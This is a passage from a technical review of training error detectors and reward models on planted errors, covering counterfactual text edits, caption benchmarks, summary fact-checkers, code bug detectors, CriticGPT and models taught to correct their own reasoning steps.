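Workers edited these reviews in both directions, so signs of editing did not indicate the label. Planted errors lack this safeguard because the edited copy is always the bad one. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. If the edited reviews had always been the bad ones, a detector could have reached the same accuracy by rejecting anything that looked edited, without reading for sentiment. Shorter edits may leave fewer traces. On the inference pairs that the workers also edited, BERT told edited text from originals about as accurately as always guessing the more common class would.

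The edited inference pairs were less useful for training. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining, on 1,700 SNLI examples plus their edited versions, 8,300 in all. They also trained it on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. On MultiNLI, a dataset for the same task with text from more genres, the augmented data gave no better accuracy than the ordinary data, though it gave better accuracy than the 1,700 unedited examples alone.

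The model trained on augmented data did worse than the model trained on just the 1,700 originals on one test, which adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. This introduces a negation without changing any labels. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. The augmented data were also less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with about 60,200 in the ordinary data. Assuming that an edit takes a worker about as long as a new example, Huang and colleagues saw no obvious value in paying for edits as training data, though they still recommended edits for tests.

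### Why narrow edits can do harm

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains the mixed results with a linear model. Its robust features have the same relationship to the label everywhere, while its spurious features predict the label only in the training data. If the edits reverse all the robust features and leave the spurious ones unchanged, training produces the ideal classifier, which gives the spurious features no weight.

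If the edits reverse only some of the robust features, each robust feature left unedited appears with one label in the original and the opposite label in the copy, just as a spurious feature does, so its weight goes to zero. Joshi and He prove that adding the edited copies can then be worse than leaving them out. In their setting, where the robust features together carry as much signal as the spurious ones, this happens when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the robust signal.

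They also tested the idea on RoBERTa. They sorted the inference edits by type, then trained the model on either 700 original examples plus 700 edits of a single type or 1,400 ordinary examples. The table shows some of the results, as the percentage of edited test examples the model got right.

| Training data | Tested on replaced words | Tested on insertions | Tested on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
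| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |

Training on each type of edit helped the model with test examples of the same type, but on the other types shown here the model did worse than when trained on ordinary data. However, training on insertions helped with deletions, and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, training on replaced words helped with every type of edit tested.

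The natural remedy is to make the edits more varied. Joshi and He added types of edit one at a time while keeping the total at 1,400 examples, and accuracy on MultiNLI rose. Collecting more edits from the same workers helped less, apparently because the new edits resembled the old ones. With more than about 2,000 examples, ordinary data worked better than edited data.

Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, let a language model rewrite movie reviews more freely than minimal edits allow. Training on the rewritten reviews improved sentiment classifiers on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, and in some settings it worked better than training on human edits. A larger edit makes more entries of d nonzero, so more features get a training signal. Some of those features will be unrelated to the label, so a developer who loosens the edits loses some of the control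 that made minimal pairs attractive.

### What pretraining changes

In the linear model, the features are fixed and each has its own weight. A pretrained network already has many useful features, and its parameters affect several of them at once, so training on one pair can change the scores of responses with errors unlike any of the edits. If the network has an internal feature that responds to many kinds of mistakes, training on planted arithmetic errors may strengthen it, and the detector will then catch other kinds too. If awkward wording separates the pairs more easily, training may instead strengthen a feature that responds to awkward wording. The derivation does not determine which will happen.

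Pretraining removes part of the problem even without edits. In the movie review experiment, a small network without pretraining scored 55.7% on edited reviews after training only on originals, while BERT scored 82.2%. But a better pretrained model also has less to gain from edits. Joshi and He trained models on ordinary and augmented data of the same size and tested them on MultiNLI. BERT scored 60.2% with augmented data and 59.7% with ordinary data, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with augmented data and 73.8% with ordinary data.

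These models are small by current standards, and few tests have used larger ones. *COFFEQA* (October 2026) notes that counterfactual augmentation for fine-tuning large language models has received limited attention. *Macro* (2026) tested it on text classification with Google's Gemma3-12B. Fine-tuning on ordinary examples gave most of the improvement, which left little room for augmentation. Adding the paper's own counterfactuals raised accuracy slightly further on both datasets, while adding counterfactuals from an older method lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%.

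Large models can also write the edits, though not always reliably. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) reports that methods that ask a language model for only one attempt at an edit often fail to change the label. When the model revised its edits in response to feedback, the edits were more reliable and improved the models trained on them. Neither paper trained an error detector, so both give only indirect evidence about reward models.

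### Wrong captions that a text-only model can spot

Vision-language models are a closer parallel to reward models. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well a caption matches an image. To test it, researchers introduce an error into a correct caption and check whether CLIP scores the original higher.

In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that rules for inserting these errors produced captions like "olives and grapes inside a plate" and "the grass is eating the horse". They gave the captions to two models that never saw the images, one that rates plausibility and one that checks grammar. On nine of ten existing tasks, such text-only models beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

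These artifacts had made fine-tuning CLIP on captions with planted errors, a popular training method, look much better than it was. On test captions generated by rules, ordinary fine-tuning reached 77.1% accuracy, while training on replaced words reached 94.5%, close to the human score of 95.3%. On SugarCrepe, the new test that Hsieh and colleagues built, the same training raised accuracy only from 84.8% to 88.3%. For swapped words, the gain shrank from 25.7 points to 5.4.

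SugarCrepe used ChatGPT to write fluent, plausible wrong captions, and people removed those that still fit the image. A program then compared two text-only models' scores for the right and wrong captions. For every pair in which the right caption scored higher by some margin, it kept one in which the wrong caption scored higher by about the same margin. After this filtering, both models performed at chance.

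The filtering worked only against the models used for it. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025), the grammar model that Hsieh's team had used scored 52.7% on SugarCrepe, but another from the same family scored 68.5%. A captioning model that received no images during the test scored 82.4%, compared with 72.9% for CLIP. Some wrong captions add an object or attribute, which makes them longer and therefore less probable to a language model. On those, choosing the more probable caption was right more than 90% of the time.

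Udandarao and colleagues recommend making the right and wrong captions by the same process and using several of each. A later version of the test, SugarCrepe++, requires two differently worded correct captions to score higher than the wrong one. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains that this prevents a model from relying only on differences in wording. Newer benchmarks have related weaknesses. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a test about diagrams, without seeing the diagrams. They used clues from the wording of the questions and general knowledge.

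The same check works for error detectors. A developer can hide the article from a detector of summary errors, or the problem from a detector of reasoning errors, and see how well it still tells intact copies from damaged ones. If it does well without information it should need, the planted errors contain clues that natural errors may lack.

### Oversensitivity to harmless edits

If every edited caption in the training data is wrong, a model can do well by learning to recognize edits. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with an image of brown grass. A version of CLIP fine-tuned on wrong captions correctly scored "brown grass" (0.152) above "blue grass" (0.143). But it scored "chestnut grass", which is also correct, at 0.134, below the wrong caption.

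To measure the problem, Kamath and colleagues added a second correct caption to each test example by replacing a word with a near-synonym or swapping two phrases without changing the meaning. A model passed only if it scored both correct captions above the wrong one. On replaced words, a fine-tuned model called DAC-LLM scored 87.6% on the usual test and 48.9% on the stricter one. Ordinary CLIP scored 61.6% and 46.8%, so DAC-LLM's lead fell from 26 points to about 2. People scored 97% on both tests.

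A detector trained on planted errors could raise false alarms on correct responses with unusual wording. A test set made only of originals and damaged copies would not reveal this, because it contains no edited responses that are still correct.

Training on harmless edits as well as harmful ones helps. Kamath and colleagues produced one of each for 591,753 captions. For edits that replaced words, adding the harmless ones to training raised accuracy on the stricter test from 55.7% to 58.0%. The model also ranked one correct caption above the wrong one and the other below it less often, in 16.9% of examples instead of 21.0%. But accuracy on the usual test fell from 73.9% to 69.0%. Some of the gain from training on wrong captions alone probably came from penalizing edits in general.

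The gradient shows why harmless edits help. In the three-feature example, an awkward but correct paraphrase has features (1, 0, 1) and the damaged copy has (0, 0, 1). Their difference is (1, 0, 0), so the awkward wording cancels out and only the arithmetic gets a training signal. This works only if the harmless edit leaves the same traces as the harmful one.

Looser paraphrases do not meet that condition. One earlier team had added ordinary paraphrases to its training data. On the stricter test, Kamath and colleagues found that this left accuracy on replaced words almost unchanged and lowered accuracy on swaps from 61.6% to 45.4%. Harmless edits of one type also did little to improve accuracy on another. A model trained only on swaps, both harmless and harmful, scored 51.6% on replaced words, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on both swaps and replacements. A developer who plants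 several types of error therefore probably needs a matching harmless edit for each. For swapped names in a summary, the harmless edit could replace a company's name with another name the article uses for the same company.

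## Detectors for factual errors in summaries and bugs in code

Researchers have trained detectors on errors planted in summaries and code, then tested them on both planted and natural errors. Nearly all of these experiments measure only detection.

Many of the results are in balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of correct outputs that the detector accepts. Guessing gives 50%. Doubling the balanced accuracy and subtracting 100 gives the gap between recall and the false-alarm rate, so a detector at 75% flags wrong outputs 50 percentage points more often than correct ones.

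### Summaries with planted and natural errors

Goyal and Durrett trained detectors on two kinds of planted errors. They made about 50,000 examples with FactCC's rules, which swap names and numbers or add negations, and 40,000 from the low-ranked paraphrases described earlier. They did this separately for CNN and Daily Mail stories and for XSum's BBC articles.

They also compared three designs of detector. The simplest takes the article and the summary and classifies the whole summary as correct or wrong. The second, DAE (dependency arc entailment), links the words of the summary by grammar and classifies each link as supported by the article or not. For example, the link between "seven" and "games" can be right while the link between "games" and "arrested" is wrong. DAE rejects a summary if any link is unsupported. The third, DAE-Weak, works the same way but is trained on labels for whole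 summaries. Its training assumes that every link in a correct summary is right, and that a wrong summary has at least one wrong link that does not appear in the article.

The table compares accuracy on held-out planted errors with balanced accuracy on two natural test sets, whose summaries people had checked. These sets contain 503 CNN and Daily Mail summaries by ten models and 500 XSum summaries, mostly by four models.

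| Planted training errors | Detector | CNN/Daily Mail, planted (%) | CNN/Daily Mail, natural (%) | XSum, planted (%) | XSum, natural (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Whole summary | 96.4 | 72.3 | 96.1 | 50.9 |
| Rules | DAE | 95.4 | 76.7 | 94.3 | 51.2 |
| Rules | DAE-Weak | 94.8 | 75.2 | 95.3 | 53.6 |
| Paraphrases | Whole summary | 91.2 | 64.4 | 97.9 | 54.2 |
| Paraphrases | DAE | 97.3 | 72.1 | 97.1 | 53.0 |
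| Paraphrases | DAE-Weak | 97.8 | 71.1 | 95.9 | 51.6 |

Accuracy on planted errors was above 90% in every case, so it did not predict the difference between the two natural test sets. It was also a poor basis for deciding when to stop training, because as training on the CNN and Daily Mail data went on, accuracy on held-out planted errors rose steadily while accuracy on natural errors fluctuated. Goyal and Durrett used summaries that people had labeled to help choose which version of each detector to test, so even the results of around 75% depended on some natural errors.

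On XSum, the detectors flagged wrong summaries only 2 to 8 percentage points more often than correct ones. The mix of error types explains part of this, since most of BART's errors on XSum introduced new information, which FactCC's rules rarely do. But the detectors probably also missed many errors that came from misreading the article, the kind the rules were meant to imitate. If those made up 40% of the errors in the test set, a detector that caught all of them, missed the rest and raised no false alarms would score 70%, higher than these detectors did.

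Goyal and Durrett then trained the same designs on 2,000 XSum summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words. DAE's balanced accuracy on natural XSum errors rose to 78.7%. The detector that judges whole summaries reached only 65.6% and DAE-Weak 70.9%, so much of the benefit came from knowing where the errors were. Planting errors also provides their locations, without human annotation, but on XSum the planted errors didn't match the natural ones.

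The best detector trained on these human labels scored 55.9% when Goyal and Durrett tested it on CNN and Daily Mail summaries. DAE scored 76.7% on the same test after training on rule-based errors in the same kind of article. Natural errors can therefore be worse training data than planted ones if they come from a different source than the test summaries. The two test sets also came from different annotation projects, so differences in what people counted as an error may have contributed to the low score.

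Changing the summarizer affected the detector's accuracy much less than changing the dataset. For each of four summarizers, Goyal and Durrett trained DAE on labeled XSum summaries with and without examples from that summarizer. Leaving them out changed accuracy by less than 3 points, and accuracy rose slightly for three of the four. So the detector did not need to train on a summarizer's own errors when it had trained on those of similar models. All four summarizers were trained on the same unreliable XSum references, which may have led them to make similar errors.

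Goyal and Durrett also used the human-trained detector to find unsupported words in XSum's reference summaries, then trained a summarizer to ignore those words. Seven annotators judged summaries of 50 articles. On average, they accepted 46.5% of this model's summaries as factual, compared with 37.4% for a model trained without this step. The detector only filtered the training data, so the summarizer got no reward from it and had little opportunity to exploit it.

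*Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) cites these findings as a reason to avoid planted errors. Its dataset consists of summaries that language models wrote normally, in which GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages. The errors are natural, but the accuracy of the labels depends on GPT-4o's judgment.

### Fact-checkers trained on harder synthetic data

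The strongest evidence in favor of training on planted errors comes from *MiniCheck* (2024), which trained small fact-checking models mainly to find natural errors by language models. Its researchers thought earlier detectors failed because a sentence may contain several facts and the support for one fact may be spread over several source sentences. In one example, a summary says that airlines blame delays on weather and labor problems and that experts disagree, but the expert in the article accepted the weather excuse and rejected only the labor one.

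The researchers plant an error by changing the document and leaving the claim alone. Their first method works in four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a claim that a person wrote into separate facts.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact, which support it only when combined.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences. The claim is now supported.
4. GPT-4 writes another document with one sentence left out, and checks that the remaining information no longer supports the fact.

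Suppose the claim is that a bridge opened in 1932. The first document might say that the bridge opened in the same year as the library, and that the library opened in 1932. The second document would leave out one of those statements. The claim is identical in both cases, so a detector cannot tell them apart by noticing an awkward edit to the claim. The method also produces claims that go beyond the document, which FactCC's rules rarely produce.

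The second method starts from real documents, to make the text more realistic. GPT-4 summarizes a passage, and the program removes one sentence of the passage at a time. GPT-4 then labels which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. Together the two methods produced 14,000 examples. For their best model, the researchers combined these with 21,000 examples from ANLI, a natural language inference dataset that people wrote to fool models.

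The researchers tested the detectors on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark they built by combining ten datasets with human labels. In nine of them, models wrote the claims, and nobody inserted errors. The researchers left out two other datasets because their errors were planted. The best MiniCheck model has 770 million parameters and reached an average balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the 13,000 test examples cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

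The model scored 74.3% on the benchmark's XSum portion, whereas Goyal and Durrett's detectors trained on planted errors had scored 51% to 54% on their own sample of XSum summaries. Planting errors differently and using a larger pretrained model can evidently raise detection from near chance to a useful level.

When the researchers removed the synthetic data and kept the ANLI examples, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 59.9%. Much of that drop of almost 15 points came from the detector's threshold between "supported" and "unsupported". With a separate threshold tuned for each dataset, the scores were 75.1% with the synthetic data and 69.1% without it, a difference of 6 points. A developer who has no labeled natural errors can't tune the threshold this way, and so would get the larger benefit from the synthetic data.

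The researchers also tested simpler ways to create errors, such as asking GPT-4 to insert them into summary sentences. A detector trained on those errors did worse than chance on examples from the first MiniCheck method. But the researchers designed and planted the errors in those examples themselves, so the comparison does not show how much the more elaborate procedure helps with natural errors.

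On a sample of 80 examples, the automatic labels matched the researchers' final judgment 80% of the time for the first method and 78% for the second. Individual researchers agreed with that judgment 85% and 88% of the time. Many disagreements were about reasonable inferences, such as whether a couple who lived in a town after their wedding had also married there.

Later detectors have built on these methods. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on public data that included examples of both MiniCheck types. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, on twelve datasets. FaithLens scored 86.4%, compared with 86.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 80.7% for a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. These scores come from a cleaned version of the benchmark, so they are not comparable with MiniCheck's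 original 74.7%.

The contribution of the planted errors is easier to see in the intermediate steps. The original Llama model scored 56.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on 52,000 examples, some of them from ANLI, raised this to 79.1%. For the full method, Si and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, a much larger reasoning model, write an explanation for each example in the first stage of training. They discarded examples where its verdict disagreed with the label, where the explanation was unhelpful, or where the example did little to help with other kinds of claim. Without any of this filtering, the score was 81.2%. The last stage was reinforcement learning, which rewarded the detector for correct verdicts and for explanations that helped a weaker model reach the correct verdict. This stage trained the detector, and no policy wrote new text to get past it.

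Some of FaithLens's success therefore comes from its strong teacher, which scored 84.4% by itself. Small differences between the top scores are also unreliable. ClearCheck, a detector trained partly on synthetic data, scored 87.2% on the CNN portion of the benchmark in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) and 72.8% in the comparison by Si and colleagues.

Detectors did much worse on *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of summaries by ten then-recent language models. Three MiniCheck models had balanced accuracies of 50.5% to 55.0%, but GPT-4o, which had no special training on planted errors, scored only 56.3%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) explains that the 75 articles came from cases where detectors often disagreed about the summaries. When two detectors disagree, one must be wrong, so choosing articles this way lowers the scores of those detectors and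 similar ones. The errors were still detectable, since OpenAI's o3-mini-high reached 84.0% with that paper's prompting method.

### Real bugs and the effect of rare errors

A detector for bugs in code might perform poorly because real bugs differ from planted ones, or because real bugs are rare. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, by He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, separates these two reasons. It covers three simple kinds of bug in Python: using the wrong variable, using the wrong operator and swapping two arguments. Their detector found a wrong-variable bug in a function that shifts an image horizontally and vertically. The function should have checked both distances for large values, but it checked the horizontal one twice.

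They fine-tuned CuBERT, a model pretrained on code, on equal numbers of clean functions and functions with random planted bugs. They then used three test sets to measure how well it detected uses of the wrong variable.

| Test set | Functions with bugs | Clean functions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs, balanced | 336 | 336 | Nearly perfect |
| Real bugs, balanced | 336 | 336 | Precision down 7%, recall down 56% |
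| Real bugs, mostly clean code | 336 | 61,539 | Precision of 3% |

The second set replaces the planted bugs with real ones from GitHub that developers later fixed. Because the balance of buggy and clean functions stays the same, the loss of recall comes from the difference between planted and real bugs. The third set has the same bugs and many more clean functions, which lowers precision but cannot change recall.

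One detector, which He and colleagues trained only on planted bugs, shows how large this effect is. On the third test set, its recall was 35.4%, so it found 119 of the 336 bugs. Its precision was 3.4%, so it raised about 3,470 flags, of which about 3,350 were false alarms. That is a false-alarm rate of 3,350 / 61,539, or 5.4%.

With equal numbers of buggy and clean functions, the same two rates would give a precision of

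0.354 / (0.354 + 0.054) = 0.87.

The 3% precision is therefore mostly due to the ratio of buggy to correct code in the test set. But the detector misses almost two thirds of the bugs whatever that ratio is.

The table applies the same rates to other shares of faulty code. The last column shows how many errors would remain if a developer discarded everything the detector flagged.

| Share of functions with a bug | Precision | Share with a bug after filtering |
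|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 41% |
| 20% | 62% | 15% |
| 5% | 26% | 3.5% |
| 0.54%, as in the third test set | 3.4% | 0.37% |

Bugs are rare in published code because it has been through review and use, but a policy in training makes mistakes far more often. Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, started from 6,900 Python functions written by three early code models. After leaving out the tasks that depended most on other code, they still had 1,997 functions that failed their tests, or at least 29% of the total. For a detector that covers all kinds of bug, the many false alarms in the third test set are therefore a poor guide to how it would perform on a policy's code. The loss of recall matters more, because a higher error rate doesn't reduce the share of errors missed. A detector that looks only for wrong variables would still be looking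 for a rarer kind of bug, since most faulty functions have some other fault.

### Adding a few real bugs

He and colleagues proposed training in two phases. The first uses about 150,000 clean functions and the same number with planted bugs, to teach the model what kind of mistake to look for. The second uses a few hundred real bugs and many clean functions, to show the model what real bugs look like and how rare they are. For wrong-variable bugs, the second phase used 626 real bugs and 118,888 clean functions.

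They compared this with four other ways of training. "Mixed" combines all the data in one phase. "Planted twice" keeps the two phases but replaces the real bugs in the second with planted ones. It is a control because it teaches the model that bugs are rare without showing it any real ones. The figures are percentages on mostly clean code.

| Training | Wrong variable: precision | Recall | Wrong operator: precision | Recall | Swapped arguments: precision | Recall |
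|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted only | 3.4 | 35.4 | 9.7 | 49.1 | 1.3 | 39.8 |
| Real only | 0 | 0 | 47.7 | 25.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 5.7 | 24.1 | 13.0 | 41.6 | 2.0 | 32.9 |
| Planted twice | 35.6 | 6.3 | 26.9 | 5.9 | 44.2 | 7.7 |
| Planted, then real | 64.8 | 13.7 | 52.3 | 44.0 | 73.7 | 5.7 |

When trained on real bugs alone, the model flagged nothing for two of the three bug types. A few hundred real bugs among tens of thousands of clean functions were not enough to learn from, so the model needed to train on planted bugs first. Training on a mix of planted and real bugs also worked poorly, probably because the planted bugs far outnumbered the real ones.

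Compared with the control, which used planted bugs in the second phase, the benefit of using real ones varied by bug type. For wrong variables, the detector found 46 bugs instead of 21 and raised 25 false alarms instead of 38. For wrong operators, it found 216 bugs instead of 29, but false alarms also rose, from 79 to 197. The result for swapped arguments was mixed, as the detector found 14 bugs instead of 19 but raised 5 false alarms instead of 24.

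Much of the gain in precision came from flagging less. The best detector for wrong variables found 46 of the 336 bugs, whereas the one trained only on planted bugs found 119. That may suit a programmer who has to read every warning, but a reward model with the same recall would accept 86% of the errors. He and colleagues compared detectors across all thresholds using average precision, which summarizes precision at every level of recall. For wrong variables and wrong operators, training on planted and then real bugs gave three to four times the average precision of training on planted bugs alone or on the mixture. It had no clear advantage for swapped arguments.

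The same paper tests bugs from BugLab, whose generator learns to plant bugs that are hard for a detector to find. For wrong-variable bugs, a detector trained on BugLab's bugs had a recall of 50.6%, compared with 36.3% for the same design trained on random bugs. But its precision of 1.2% implies that it also flagged about 24% of clean functions, compared with about 15% for the other detector, so balanced accuracy rose only from about 61% to 64%. Adding a phase of training on real bugs raised precision to 67%, but the detector then found only two of the 336 bugs. For wrong-operator bugs, starting with BugLab's bugs clearly helped. After the phase with real bugs, recall was 32.2%, compared with 11.8% when training started with random bugs, and precision was also higher.

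He and his colleagues also ran their detectors on the latest versions of more than a thousand public projects and checked 100 warnings of each type by hand. Of the wrong-variable warnings, 50 were bugs, 10 were code quality problems such as unused variables, and 40 were false alarms. Of the wrong-operator warnings, only 6 were bugs and 80 were code quality problems, such as writing `== None` where Python's conventions call for `is None`. The detector had learned to flag these problems because developers had fixed them in the training data. Natural errors therefore have a labeling problem of their own, since a developer's fix may be a change of style.

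### Mutants and the bugs that models write

Software testers have long used planted bugs to measure how good their tests are. In mutation testing, a program makes many small changes to working code, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and runs the project's tests on each changed version, or mutant. The tests are considered better if they fail on more of the mutants. This assumes that tests which catch mutants also catch real bugs. Tambon and colleagues point out that the method depends on knowing what faults in the code look like, and that a model's faults may differ from a programmer's.

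"Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code: An Empirical Study" sorted 333 faulty functions written by Codex, CodeGen and PanGu-Coder into ten categories. Some functions had several faults and received more than one label. The most common label was misinterpretation of the task, at 20.8% of all labels, followed by a missing corner case at 15.3%. Calls to functions that did not exist, careless mistakes such as redundant conditions, and unfinished code each made up 9.6%. None of the ten categories is specifically about wrong variables, wrong operators or swapped arguments, although these errors could fall under a broader category.

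In one task, Codex had to write a function that lists the flags a command-line program accepts. The function collected the flags correctly but then sorted them, which made the answer wrong because the task hadn't asked for sorting. In another, Codex had to write a function that checks whether a host name refers to the local computer. The function recognized three standard names but not the computer's own. Both functions look reasonable on their own, so a detector would have to compare them with the task to find the fault. Small mutations of correct code will rarely add an unwanted step such as sorting. Deleting a condition could reproduce the host name error, but only if the original code checked for the computer's own name.

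The mix of faults also depended on the model. Missing corner cases made up 23.5% of the labels for Codex, the strongest of the three, and 5.6% for CodeGen. Misinterpretations were more common in the two weaker models. All three models are now old, so a mix of planted bugs that matched theirs would probably be out of date for current models. The study did not test whether detectors trained on mutants can find the models' bugs.

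### A critic trained on inserted bugs

McAleese and colleagues tested a detector on model-written code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code. Each contractor had access to an existing critic model and tried to insert bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. The contractor then described the bug as if writing a code review, and ranked that description against three critiques by language models.

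OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train a critic, CriticGPT, to score well with it. The critic was the policy in this training, and OpenAI did not train a code-writing model against it, so the results concern bug detection and how useful the critiques were to people.

On inserted bugs, CriticGPT caught far more than experienced contractors did, and raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The researchers estimated that ordinary ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to reach the same catch rate.

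The test of CriticGPT on natural bugs used ChatGPT answers in which an earlier reviewer had already pointed out a clear problem. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time and to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. The training thus carried over to natural bugs, although the advantage over people was smaller than on inserted bugs. Raters' preferences also reflect style and the number of false claims, so they don't measure recall.

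The version of CriticGPT with only reinforcement learning did better on inserted bugs than on natural ones, relative to ChatGPT. This fits the change in the mix of errors, because CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On natural bugs, its critiques could be less complete than ChatGPT's, but ChatGPT had also received more training. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural bugs.

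McAleese and colleagues recovered some of the missing errors by searching over critiques. The search repeatedly makes the critic quote another part of the code and comment on it, which produces 28 candidate critiques. It then chooses the one with the highest value of

reward model score + c × number of quoted passages,

where a larger c favors longer critiques. These find more bugs but also contain more false alarms and trivial complaints. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training a policy.

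GPT-4 judged that the critics trained only on ratings of unmodified code, where raters agreed less, did much worse on both natural and inserted bugs. In this case, training on reliable labels for somewhat unnatural errors worked better than training on unreliable labels for natural ones.

CriticGPT was also useful beyond code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training examples that a reviewer had rated flawless, most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer looked at the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the answers rated flawless. The two percentages have different denominators because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

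In the hardest test, an early critic of similar size to GPT-4 did not significantly help contractors identify correct code. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming contest problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, each with one critique. They had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution without running any code. The researchers had to sample ChatGPT many times to find correct solutions to problems this hard, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs in the failing ones. The researchers suspected that the critic had too little computing time compared with the effort spent finding the solutions, but did not test whether giving it more would help.

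## Detectors for errors in reasoning steps and agent runs

CriticGPT commented on finished code. A model that solves a problem in many steps could instead check each step as it goes and fix mistakes before they spread. Wu and colleagues tried to teach this skill with planted errors, a method they took from self-driving cars. An earlier team had trained a driving system only to imitate correct driving. On a real road the car gradually drifted onto the lane boundary, because its training had not shown it how to return to the center. The team then shifted the camera at random during training and taught the system to steer back.

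### Teaching a model to interrupt itself

Wu and colleagues left 80% of their training solutions intact and planted one to four errors at random places in the rest. For each error, a program replaced a correct step with three steps:

1. a wrong version of the step,
2. the words "Ah! I made a mistake",
3. the original, correct step.

Training on the wrong steps could teach the model to make more mistakes, so the loss skips them. The model minimizes

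−Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the t-th token (a word or part of a word) of the solution, and mₜ is 0 for tokens in a planted wrong step and 1 for the others. The model still reads the wrong step before predicting what comes next, so it can learn what an error looks like.

The team fine-tuned three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5-Math, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. For comparison, they fine-tuned a second copy of each model only on solutions without planted errors. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid, where each step fills a cell that has only one possible number left. Half of the planted Sudoku errors were illegal moves, and the other half filled a cell that still had more than one possible number. When the team planted only illegal moves, the models did not learn to correct errors.

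Training on planted errors improved the final answers only slightly. It raised accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 points in all three models. The Qwen twin already solved 92% of these problems and had little room to improve, but the Llama twin solved only 2%. On Sudoku, accuracy rose by about 10 points for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma.

To find out why, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off right after the first wrong step and had the trained model continue. They counted the error as recognized if the model next wrote that it had made a mistake, and as corrected if the following step was right. The planted errors came from the program, and the natural ones came from the model's twin. The natural errors are therefore not strictly on-policy, but the twin started from the same base model and learned the same task.

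| Model and task | Planted errors recognized | Natural errors recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Correction fell further than recognition. In multiplication, Qwen corrected 99% of planted errors and 40% of natural ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the same wrong line a quarter of the time. Neither sampling with more randomness nor giving the recognition and correction steps more weight in the loss made much difference.

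### Why covering the errors was not enough

The team tested how well the planted multiplication errors covered the natural ones. They took 100 of each twin's solutions with a calculation error. For each one, they ran their program 10,000 times on the correct version of the step containing the error. The program reproduced 95.3% of the errors for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama. They did not repeat this test for Sudoku, where recognition fell the most.

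This test starts from the steps that the twin got wrong. In training, the program planted errors in randomly chosen steps, so most landed on steps that the model could do correctly. For a correct step s and an error e, the test compares the program's p(e | s) with the model's, but it doesn't compare how often each step s goes wrong.

Suppose a model gets 2% of its steps wrong and repeats the same mistake whenever it retries one of them. It could learn to find planted errors by redoing each step and comparing the results. About 98% of planted errors would fall on steps it can do, and it would catch them all. It would catch none of its natural errors, because its second attempt would match the first. This could happen even if the program that planted the errors had included every one of the natural errors.

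The repeated wrong lines and the drop in correction both fit this explanation. The model can usually work out the right line after a planted error, but natural errors occur where it, or at least its twin, cannot. But the explanation is incomplete. Qwen recognized 78% of natural multiplication errors and corrected 40%, so in 38% of cases it flagged a line and then failed to fix it. A model that only compared each line with its own result would not flag a line that it was about to write again. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned separate mechanisms for calculating and checking, without learning to use the check to change the calculation.

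The team chose Sudoku because its moves are easier to check than to find. A move can be checked against its row, column and box, while checking a line of multiplication takes about as much work as doing it. Qwen's recognition still fell from 94% to 8% on Sudoku, which suggests that the inability to redo hard steps is not the only problem. The model may misread the board in the same way when it moves and when it checks, but nobody tested that.

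Another possible explanation is that the text around natural errors is unfamiliar to the detector. This probably matters little in multiplication. Each test solution ends at its first error, so everything before the error is correct and there are no later lines to contradict it. The lines also follow a fixed order and format, whatever their source. In Sudoku, the cells can often be filled in more than one order, so the twin's solutions may have been less familiar to the detector.

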